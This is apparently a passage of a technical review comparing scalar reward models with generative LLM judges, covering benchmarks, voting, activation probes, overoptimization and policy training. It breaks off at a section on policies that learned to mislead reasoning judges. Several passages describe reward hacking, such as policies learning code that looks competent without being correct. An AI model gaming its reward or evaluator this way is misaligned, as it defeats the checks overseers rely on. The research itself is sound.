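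In tests by Wen and colleagues, adding more votes stopped helping at five to seven votes. When GLM-4.6, a large open model, checked instructions one by one, its τ rose from 0.422 with one vote to 0.484 with five, stayed there with seven, and was 0.480 with nine. When Qwen3-32B compared whole responses, its τ peaked at 0.165 with five votes and fell to 0.158 with nine. These drops are small enough that they could be noise. The judge in *GRAM-R²*, which was already accurate, gained only 0.4 points on RM-Bench and 0.6 on JudgeBench from 16 votes.

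Longer reasoning in a single judgment often helps more than taking more votes. Turning off GLM-4.6's reasoning lowered its τ from 0.422 to 0.284, a bigger change than any number of votes produced. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% at its low reasoning setting, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high, according to results collected by Skywork. Nearly all of the improvement from low to medium came from reasoning and coding questions. More reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, and accuracy on knowledge questions fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.3%.

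Extended reasoning helped less with general judging in DeepSeek's tests. On a sample of 300 RewardBench items, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did worse than a judge with 236 billion parameters that had completed only the first stage of training. R1 had no special training as a judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

Studies of problem-solving models conflict on whether long reasoning reduces accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced models to think for between 500 and 16,000 tokens. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, extra thinking turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, and this point came sooner on easy problems. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) compared the answer a model would give now with the answer it would give after continuing the same line of thought. In mathematics, with models of up to 8 billion parameters,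 continuing rarely lost a correct answer. Most of the decline in published curves arose because hard problems take longer, so an average over the attempts still running at 10,000 tokens covers harder problems than an average at 1,000. The same effect could distort a plot of a judge's accuracy against the length of its critiques.

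## Whether scalar models detect what judges miss on verifiable tasks

In the DeepSeek comparison, all three models with a numerical output beat both generative judges on PPE Correctness, the half of the PPE benchmark with checkable answers. This may be surprising, because a generative judge can work through a solution in mathematics or code line by line.

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek suggested why scalar models may do better than judges on verifiable tasks in their paper's list of limitations. They wrote that the reason "could be" that scalar models "capture hidden features of reasoning queries and responses", while judges need stronger reasoning to examine responses thoroughly. Either claim could be true without the other, and the researchers ran no experiment to test either one.

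| Task | BTRM (scalar) | PairRM (pairwise) | CLoud (semi-scalar) | DeepSeek-GRM (judge) | DeepSeek-GRM with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 68.8 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 56.8 | 55.0 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 99.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.2 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 97.5 |
| MBPP-Plus (short programs) | 68.8 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 50.1 | 86.6 |
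| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 66.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 59.8 | 75.9 |
| Average | 66.7 | 64.8 | 62.4 | 59.8 | 91.6 |

*Percentages of pairs in which the model preferred the correct response. Guessing scores 50%.*

On code, the judge scores 50.1%, about chance, while the scalar model scores 68.8%. Code accounts for more than half of the scalar model's overall lead, so any explanation of that lead has to explain the code result above all. On the other four tasks, the judge trails by an average of 4 points, and on graduate science by only 1.2.

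A less prominent result in the same paper favors the judge. On ReaLMistake, a benchmark for finding errors, models score one response at a time. The metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sound response above a randomly chosen faulty one. DeepSeek-GRM, the judge, reached 72.2%, and BTRM, the scalar model, reached 69.3%. The test puts the scalar model at a disadvantage, though, because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts.

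### Reference answers and the scalar filter

When Liu and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer to each question, its average rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. The judge could evidently read the responses, compare them with an answer and score them, but had lacked the correct answer. This remedy requires a reference answer, and where one exists, a simple program can often make the comparison.

The other remedy was the meta reward model, the scalar filter that rates the judge's written judgments. The fewer of the 32 judgments it kept, the better the judge did on correctness:

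| Judgments kept | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| All 32, no filter | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| Best 16 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| Best 8 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| Best 1 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

When the 32 judgments disagree and the filter keeps only one, its choice determines the verdict. The combined system then starts to resemble a scalar model, with higher accuracy on correctness and lower accuracy on RMB, where BTRM was also weak.

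The filter did little for code. Keeping the best 16 judgments raised accuracy on code only from 49.9% to 50.8%, compared with 61.0% to 70.4% on IFEval. The filter and BTRM use the same Gemma network, so adding a numerical output to that network isn't enough to detect faulty programs. BTRM learned from pairs of responses and the filter from written judgments, which may be why only BTRM did well on code.

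### Three possible explanations

One explanation is that the network's activations may contain evidence that a solution is wrong even when the model can't explain the error in text, and a scalar model's output layer can use that evidence directly. If so, a simple classifier trained on a judge's own activations should be more accurate than the judge's verdicts, even after researchers control for length and style and even when the judge reasons well.

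Another possible explanation is that scalar models rely on shortcuts. Wrong answers may tend to look different from right ones, for example because a struggling model writes longer solutions. A scalar model can learn such signs without detecting any errors. If this explains its advantage, the advantage should disappear when the right and wrong answers match in style.

The last possible explanation is that the judge reasons poorly. DeepSeek's judge was built on Gemma 2, a 2024 model, and wrote fairly short critiques. If so, judges should overtake scalar models as they get better at reasoning, and the judge's mistakes should be concentrated on problems it can't solve.

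These explanations are compatible. For example, a scalar model could use real evidence in mathematics and shortcuts in code, while the judges it is compared with reason badly about both.

### Stronger judges

The weak-reasoning account is the easiest to test because much stronger judges soon became available. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared many of these with their own FARE judges in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*.

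| Judge | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| J1, 8 billion parameters | 59.2 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8 | 52.3 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | 65.9 | 54.3 |
| J1, 70 billion | 72.8 | 60.0 |
| FARE-20B | 74.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.0 | 84.9 |

*Percentages. On JudgeBench a verdict counts only if it is right in both orders, so guessing scores 25%.*

GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than BTRM on PPE Correctness, and Qwen3-8B comes within two points of BTRM with less than a third of its parameters. Scalar models therefore have no general advantage over judges in detecting wrong answers. Most of the judges' improvement came within a few months of the DeepSeek paper.

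Liu and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.6% on the reasoning questions in a small sample of RewardBench. On the full set, DeepSeek-GRM scored 83.8% on reasoning, and the scalar and pairwise models scored about 90% to 92%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the newer judges also have better underlying networks. The *WorldPM* experiments showed that a better network also improves a scalar model. In Lee and colleagues' fairer comparison, which used the same network and data for both, the judge scored far higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench's mathematics but still slightly lower on PPE Correctness. Better reasoning therefore removes much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

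### Judges that can solve a problem and still misjudge it

Weak reasoning could mean that a judge can't solve the problem, or that it can but doesn't use the solution when judging. Sun and colleagues separated these cases by having models solve problems from PPE and then, as a separate task, judge pairs of answers to the same problems. They measured

solve-to-judge gap = P(wrong verdict | the model solved the problem)

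The gap ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across the models tested. When the researchers gave the models the correct answers, every model's judging accuracy rose to about 95%.

In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2), and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly, but as a judge it then praised a response that found (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and criticized the response that found 10.

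In *S2J* training, the judge solves the problem before it compares the responses, and a correct solution earns as much as a correct verdict. Removing either reward shows what it contributes:

| Reward in training | PPE Correctness | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 | 37.3 |
| Solution only | 53.4 | 44.5 |
| Verdict only | 62.5 | 30.4 |
| Both | 65.5 | 21.1 |

*Percentages, for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B. The gap averages MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA.*

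Rewarding only solutions made the model a worse judge, so learning to solve problems doesn't automatically improve judging. Training with rewards for both solutions and judgments brought a 7-billion-parameter judge within about a point of the 27-billion-parameter BTRM.

The gap probably overstates how much usable knowledge models fail to apply when judging. A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question without knowing anything that would help it judge a response. After training, the gap was still 32.5% on GPQA, which is multiple choice, but only 12.1% on MATH, where guesses rarely succeed.

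These results also differ from the hidden-evidence account, although both involve knowledge that the verdict doesn't reflect. Qwen found that f(8) = 2 by writing out a solution. The experiment doesn't show that its activations already contained this fact when it was only reading the two responses.

Xu and colleagues chose the opposite design and kept their judges from writing reference answers. They argue that a wrong reference can mislead a judge badly, and that solving a problem is usually harder than checking a solution. If checking is easier, a scalar model might recognize a correct answer that no judge built on the same network could work out.

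### Verifying without generating

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that this is possible for one kind of reward model. An implicit reward model uses a language model's own probabilities as the reward:

reward = β × ln(π(response) / π₀(response))

where π₀ is the probability before training, π the probability after it, and β a constant. Raising the reward of a correct answer means making that answer more probable. One might therefore expect that such a model has to learn to produce correct answers before it can recognize them.

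The proof shows otherwise. Say that a model verifies a task with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ above every wrong answer to the same prompt. Start from π₀, multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rescaling shifts every reward by the same amount, so each correct answer ends up exactly δ above where it stood relative to the wrong ones, which all began with a reward of zero. The resulting model is a perfect verifier, and its chance of writing a correct answer satisfies

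P(correct, after) ≤ P(correct, before) × e^(δ/β)

Suppose the starting model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The factor is e⁵, or about 148, so a model trained with the perfect verifier still succeeds less than once in six million attempts.

Razin and colleagues showed that an implicit reward model can recognize correct answers without being able to generate them. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is hard in general, but checking one is easy. They trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of responses in which only one was a valid route. On new networks, the implicit model preferred the valid route in 99.3% of pairs, and an ordinary scalar model did so in 98.0%. When the implicit model had to write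 routes itself, it produced no valid ones.

A reward model can therefore recognize a correct answer that it couldn't have produced, so the DeepSeek suggestion is possible in principle. However, Hamiltonian cycles are a favorable case because a model can check a route just by confirming that each point appears once and that each step follows an existing connection. Checking a program can require working out what it does on an unusual input. The experiment also doesn't show that a written judgment would have missed anything, because neither model wrote a critique.

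#### Sensitivity to wording

The same paper bears on the shortcut account, because it examines how much each kind of reward model depends on the particular words in a response. Suppose that training adjusts only a scalar model's output layer. One step on a labeled pair then changes the score of a new response in proportion to

h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where each h is the activation for a prompt and response. The wording affects this change only through the activations. If a paraphrase has nearly the same activation as the original, its score moves in nearly the same way. For an implicit model, the corresponding formula compares individual tokens, and it can push the score of a paraphrase in the wrong direction.

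Razin and colleagues trained scalar and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. They wrote four responses of each type for training, then tested the models on paraphrases. The scalar models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly. Models that use the probability of "Yes" as their score, such as GenRM, behaved much like the scalar models.

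So scalar models don't just memorize the words that appear in good answers. But activations also encode length, tone and formatting, and a scalar model can learn shortcuts from those. In a test with ordinary chat data, the scalar models lost accuracy when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses. They also had no clear advantage over implicit models when both moved from chat data to mathematics and code.

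### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. Most probes compute a weighted sum of an activation's values, as a scalar reward model's output layer does. A probe is therefore close to a scalar reward model whose underlying network was never trained to predict rewards. If a probe on a judge's activations is more accurate than the judge's verdicts, the activations contain information that the verdicts don't reflect.

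The largest study of this kind is by Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*. They compared probes with verdicts for 50 openly available judges on eight benchmarks, five of which appear here:

| Benchmark | How well length predicts the label | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 0.80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
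| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |

*The last two columns show agreement with the labels, in percent.*

In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the worse answer is made to look better. The judges chose the worse answer more than half the time, while the probes chose the better one 84.6% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the linear influence of length and eight other surface features from the activations, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%. That was still well above the 50.7% they reached with shuffled labels, so the activations contained evidence of quality that was missing from the judges' verdicts.

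The JudgeBench row is more relevant to verifiable tasks because its labels are objective. On JudgeBench, the probes barely improved on the verdicts, and both did little better than guessing. Across all eight benchmarks, the probes' advantage correlated strongly with how well length predicted the label. The probes also had no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored single answers against a rubric. We would expect these results if judges are often swayed by misleading surface features. The results don't support the idea that the judges' activations encode which answer to a hard question is correct.

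The study may understate what both scalar models and judges can do. JudgeBench has only a few hundred pairs, and a probe trained on so few may miss a weak signal that a scalar model could learn from hundreds of thousands. Mukherjee and Sitaram also read each verdict from the judge's token probabilities without letting it write any reasoning first. A judge that reasons through the problem has more to base its verdict on, and its lead over a probe could be large.

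#### Narrower studies

Other probe studies are less relevant to reward models than their titles might suggest. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), before a model had written any of a program, a probe predicted whether the program would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based on prompt length. The probe's input came only from the prompt, so it must have measured how likely the model was to succeed at the task. It would give the same score to a correct program and a faulty one written for that prompt, which a reward model needs to tell apart.

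*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that probes on four judges' pre-verdict activations predicted whether swapping the order of the responses would change the verdict. A developer could use these probes to identify unreliable verdicts, but not to determine which response is right.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler method than a trained probe. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences. They scored a new answer by projecting its activation onto this average direction. The first version of the paper reported large gains over the model's own probabilities on multiple-choice questions. It also reported that the directions for science questions and for common misconceptions were nearly at right angles, and that a direction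 learned from one didn't work on the other. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the early gains are a poor basis for the hidden-evidence account.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that a probe must be trained on known correct verdicts and may need retraining whenever the judge changes. A probe trained on these labels has an advantage over a judge that hasn't seen them, and that advantage is unrelated to what the activations contain.

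#### Calibrated Decision Rewards

The strongest evidence that scalar models detect what judges miss on verifiable tasks comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). Their company, FuturixAI, built a "decision model" by adding a trained output layer to Qwen3.8-27B. The model reads a question, such as whether a response's final answer is correct, and the layer turns the last activation into a probability for each option without generating any text. The natural comparison is with the same Qwen model answering the same question through its next-token probabilities.

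| Model | PPE Correctness, single answers (AUROC) | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0.809 | 78.0 | 89.1 |
| Same Qwen model, token probabilities | 0.709 | 70.8 | 84.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 0.708 | 74.4 | 95.1 |

*JudgeBench and RM-Bench figures are accuracy in percent.*

The decision model's lead could come from evidence already in Qwen's activations or from training that changed them. To separate these, Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a new output layer to the unmodified Qwen model. They measured the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, where lower is better and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. On PPE, Qwen's token probabilities scored 0.217, the new layer on its unmodified activations scored 0.198, and a new layer on the decision model's activations scored 0.177. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came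 from evidence of correctness that was already in Qwen's activations but was not reflected in its immediate answer.

The comparison with the scalar model is less clear. The PPE test pools single answers to different prompts, which again puts a Bradley–Terry model at a disadvantage, and the scalar model, from Skywork, is less than a third the size of the decision model. Even so, the scalar model did better on PPE's code and graduate-science questions. It also did much better on RM-Bench, though the pairs in that benchmark resemble the scalar model's training data.

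Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't test a judge that writes a critique. *JudgeProfile* reports a JudgeBench score of at least 87.0% for Qwen 3.6-27B, a judge of about the same size from an earlier generation. The test conditions may differ, but the score suggests that written reasoning can recover more than a trained output layer does. Activations can therefore be more accurate than an immediate verdict on correctness, but no result here shows them to be more accurate than a well-reasoned one.

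### Preferences that written criteria miss

A critique could also fall short because some signs of quality are hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in seven fields, including mathematics and software. Its data include 2.8 million texts and real decisions about them, such as votes on mathematical answers, prizes, and whether a project accepted a proposed code change.

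Three models predicted these decisions. The first used only programs that check a text automatically, for example by counting how many failing tests a code change fixes. The second also used written criteria that a language model applied to the text. The full model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, learned from the text itself as well. The "articulability gap" is the part of the preference that the full model predicts and the programs and criteria don't. It ranged from 8% to 26% across the mathematics tasks and 8% to 28% across the software tasks.

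An obvious objection is that the researchers may have failed to think of the right criteria. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria and then estimated the value of those still missing with a technique that ecologists use to count unseen animals:

missing value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ) + allowance for rare, valuable criteria

Here G is the improvement from the last round of proposals and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added one percentage point and a fifth of its proposals were new, the first term is 1 × 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter of a point. This assumes the search finds the most valuable criteria first, and the allowance covers exceptions.

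A model with direct access to the text can learn things about mathematics and software that a list of criteria leaves out. But the labels record what people chose, and a correct proof can lose votes to a more elegant one. According to human annotators, the gaps tended to appear when a work was novel, surprising or clearly written, and none of these qualities makes an answer correct. The criteria were also general, while a judge's critique can identify a specific error, such as line 12 of a program failing on an empty list. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. Their results are better evidence about taste in technical fields than about a judge's ability to find errors.

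### Shortcuts on code

A judge can usually find the right answer to a mathematics problem by calculating, but a program may look sound and fail only on an input that nobody has mentioned. Programs that the decision model rated more than 90% likely to be correct were correct only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that a model that doesn't run code can't detect an edge case that fails a hidden test.

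Scalar models don't run code either, yet BTRM was right on 68.8% of the MBPP-Plus pairs, and the Skywork model beat the decision model on code. They must be picking up something visible in the text, which could be the fault itself or something that merely accompanies correct programs, such as checks for unusual inputs or a short, conventional structure.

BTRM's training data make the second possibility plausible. Of the five public datasets that Liu and colleagues name, only MATH consists of problems with checkable answers. Unless their internal data included tested programs, BTRM learned to judge code mainly from general preferences, which favor code that looks competent. Among ordinary responses, code that looks competent is more likely to be correct, so judging by appearance raises benchmark accuracy. Appearance is much less safe as a reward, because a policy can learn to write code that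 looks competent without being correct.

Newer scalar models can't all be relying on shortcuts alone, since Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 95.1% on RM-Bench, which includes responses with misleading styles. But RM-Bench tests known kinds of style, so it doesn't rule out reliance on subtler cues, such as those that might distinguish working programs from faulty ones.

Generative judges can check code by running it, which scalar models cannot do. Liu and colleagues propose giving judges tools such as code interpreters, partly because their own judge made mistakes in calculation and pattern matching. A judge given the results of a test run would not have to infer how the program behaves.

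### An experiment that would decide it

The DeepSeek result holds for judges built on Gemma 2, but GPT-5's 87.0% on PPE Correctness contradicts the general claim that judges miss what scalar models detect. The hidden-features explanation has partial support. Unmodified activations contained more evidence of correctness than an immediate answer expressed, but nobody has shown that they contain more than a judge can find by reasoning. For code, where the original gap was largest, it is still unknown whether scalar models detect real evidence of correctness or rely on shortcuts.

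In a decisive experiment, researchers would train a scalar model and a reasoning judge from the same strong network, using the same labels and one set of programs with known test results. They would also fit probes to the judge's activations before it starts to write and just before it gives its verdict. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) supplies part of the method. It trains separate probes to predict whether a program is correct and whether a code judge will assess it correctly, then tests whether the predictions remain accurate on unfamiliar data.

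The two answers in each test pair would need to differ as little as possible except in correctness. One way to do this is to make two versions of a working program, one with a small edit that introduces a fault and one with an edit that changes just as much text but doesn't affect what the program does. Both versions would then have the same length, layout and apparent care.

If scalar models rely on shortcuts, their accuracy should fall to chance on these pairs while the judge's does not drop. If the judge's weakness is reasoning, its accuracy should rise as it reasons for longer, until it exceeds the scalar model's. If there is hidden evidence, the scalar model and the early probe should stay more accurate than the judge however long it reasons. A late probe that is right where the verdict is wrong would indicate another kind of failure, in which the judge's activations contain the evidence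 but its written verdict doesn't reflect it.

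## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of reward

A benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, but a policy changes as it trains, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. An error too rare to affect a benchmark score can determine what the policy learns. Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw for which the reward model mistakenly adds a point, and all responses otherwise score the same. Fully training the policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e^10, or about 22,000, so about 96% of its responses then have the flaw.

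### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a scalar model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward model, to label comparisons instead. They trained smaller scalar models on those labels, then optimized a policy against each one and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's outputs.

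The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, leveled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d × (u − v ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and u and v are constants for each reward model. The peak comes where the slope is zero, at d = e^(u/v − 1). If u is 1 and v is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and is back to zero when d reaches 7.4.

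Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount. A KL penalty slowed the policy's movement along the curve but didn't raise the peak, so it worked no better than stopping training early.

Most later experiments copy this design, often with a large generative judge as the gold model. Their results are only as reliable as that judge's assessments of the strange responses a policy may learn to write.

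### Reward variance

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy writes four responses equally often. Reward model X scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which is a perfect ranking. Reward model Y scores them 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, which puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order. Basic policy training pushes each response up or down in proportion to its score minus the average score. The best response gets a push of 0.015 from X and 0.5 from Y, so the policy learns much faster from Y despite the mistake.

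Reward variance measures this spread:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score)² over the responses the policy would write

It is 0.000125 for X and 0.13 for Y. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to both true quality and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is.

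A developer could fix X by multiplying its scores by 33, but rescaling doesn't fix a reward model that mainly separates responses the policy almost never writes. GRPO's rescaling restores the spread but magnifies errors along with real differences. It also can't help when a judge gives every response in a group the same score, and judges that give whole-number scores are more prone to such ties than scalar models.

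To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five scalar models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. A published reward model supplied the true scores. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
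|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

*Accuracy in percent. The table leaves out two of the five mixtures.*

The squeezed scores improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true scores. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations cover only seven reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

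The reward model's accuracy still matters in longer runs. With the imperfect reward models, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. The reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, even though they would have ranked near the top of a benchmark of other models' responses.

The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and similar scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public scalar reward models, and none was best for every policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4%, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the reward used for training, but not the largest rise in true quality, because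 the model was inaccurate.

### A comparison on mathematics

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) trains the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B, against scalar models and against judges. Training used 3,000 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, because the same equation or matrix can be written in many forms. The reward models had no reference answers.

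| Reward during training | Type | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Scalar | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted judge | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Prompted judge | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted judge | 41.9 | 16.5 |
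| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompted judge | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| J1-Qwen3-32B | Trained judge | 43.4 | 18.8 |

*Percentage of problems the policy solved after training. The mathematics column averages five competitions.*

The trained judge led the best scalar model by 7.3 points on mathematics, but it had four times as many parameters and was built on a newer network. The Skywork model and the Llama judge are a fairer comparison because both are built on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave nearly the same result, so writing a judgment was not enough to help. The Qwen3-1.7B judge did better than either with about a fifth of the parameters, so size can't fully explain the differences. The most likely reason for its lead is that it can reason at length, which the Llama model was not trained to do.

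Some of the published scores for one competition look like single attempts, although the paper describes them as averages of 16. Without that competition, the trained judge still scores higher than the best scalar model, 45.9% to 39.4%.

Rule-based rewards also did worse than the best judges. On the hard-to-check problems, a program that compares answers with reference answers raised the policy to only 35.7%, while a trained judge with the same references raised it to 43.2%. The program did better on easy-to-check problems, at 39.6%, but a judge without the references reached 41.2% on the same problems.

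Part of the trained judge's advantage came from the responses it was trained on. Aggarwal and colleagues used responses written by the policy and labeled right or wrong by GPT-OSS-120B. When they instead trained the same judge on responses from a Llama model or from the larger Qwen3-8B, it became more accurate on responses of that kind. But the policies trained against these judges scored 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly below the 41.9% reached with the untrained judge. The scalar models were public ones that had not been trained on this policy's responses. A scalar model built on Qwen3-32B and trained on the same labels might have closed much of the gap.

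On open-ended requests, the policy learned from either a scalar model or an untrained copy of itself acting as a pairwise judge. With thinking turned on, policies trained against the small judge and the Skywork model had similar length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, at 43.9% and 43.0%. With thinking turned off, the judge-trained policy led by 41.4% to 34.9%. Athene had been the worst scalar model on mathematics, but on creative writing in Arena-Hard, another automatic test of chat responses, the policy trained against it scored slightly higher than the judge-trained one, 15.8% to 14.7%. Language models scored both tests, so a policy could also have gained by producing responses that such judges generally rate highly.

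### More accurate judges, weaker policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that reasoning usually did not make judges better for training models on creative writing, even if it does on mathematics. The study compared two kinds of generative judge. An answer-only judge names the better of two stories immediately, and a thinking judge reasons first.

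The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge trained on the Reddit votes in LitBench, and it matched 79% of held-out votes. Its verdicts on pairs of human-written stories were the training labels for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate the labels, and the thinking judges were trained with reinforcement learning. At every size, the thinking judge matched the gold judge's verdicts more often than the answer-only judge did.

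The researchers trained the policy with online direct preference optimization (online DPO), which needs only a winner from each pair of responses. The policy writes two stories, the judge compares them in both orders, and the trainer discards the pair if the verdicts cancel out. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with each response's score replaced by an implicit reward based on the policy's own probabilities. The policy therefore becomes more likely to write the winner and less likely to write the loser.

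The gold judge compared policies from throughout each run, and the results were converted to Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used in chess.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
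| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

*Elo points. A positive number means that the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached the higher peak.*

Policies trained against answer-only judges were better than those trained against thinking judges in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead over all eight was 126 points, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. They also lost less between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 points compared with 130 for policies trained against thinking judges. The intervals don't include variation between repeated training runs.

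Even within one judge's training, higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps of reinforcement learning and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Size was a more dependable guide for answer-only judges, where a 4-billion-parameter policy did best with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Among thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

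These Elo leads are weak evidence of better writing. The gold judge was also an answer-only model, so it and the answer-only judges may have shared preferences that people don't have. A different, larger Qwen judge compared the best policies in two of the settings and preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the Elo gap.

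The study tested no scalar model. An answer-only judge resembles one in reaching its verdict without written reasoning, but it compares stories in pairs.

### Policies that learned to mislead reasoning judges

A study at Meta seemed at first to find the opposite. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and had it reason at length before scoring responses to general requests from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned from about 164,000 of its scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. Reasoning judges first imitated the gold judge's reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

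r = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

and −1 for an invalid score. For policy training, the researchers used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, which gives finer distinctions than a whole number.

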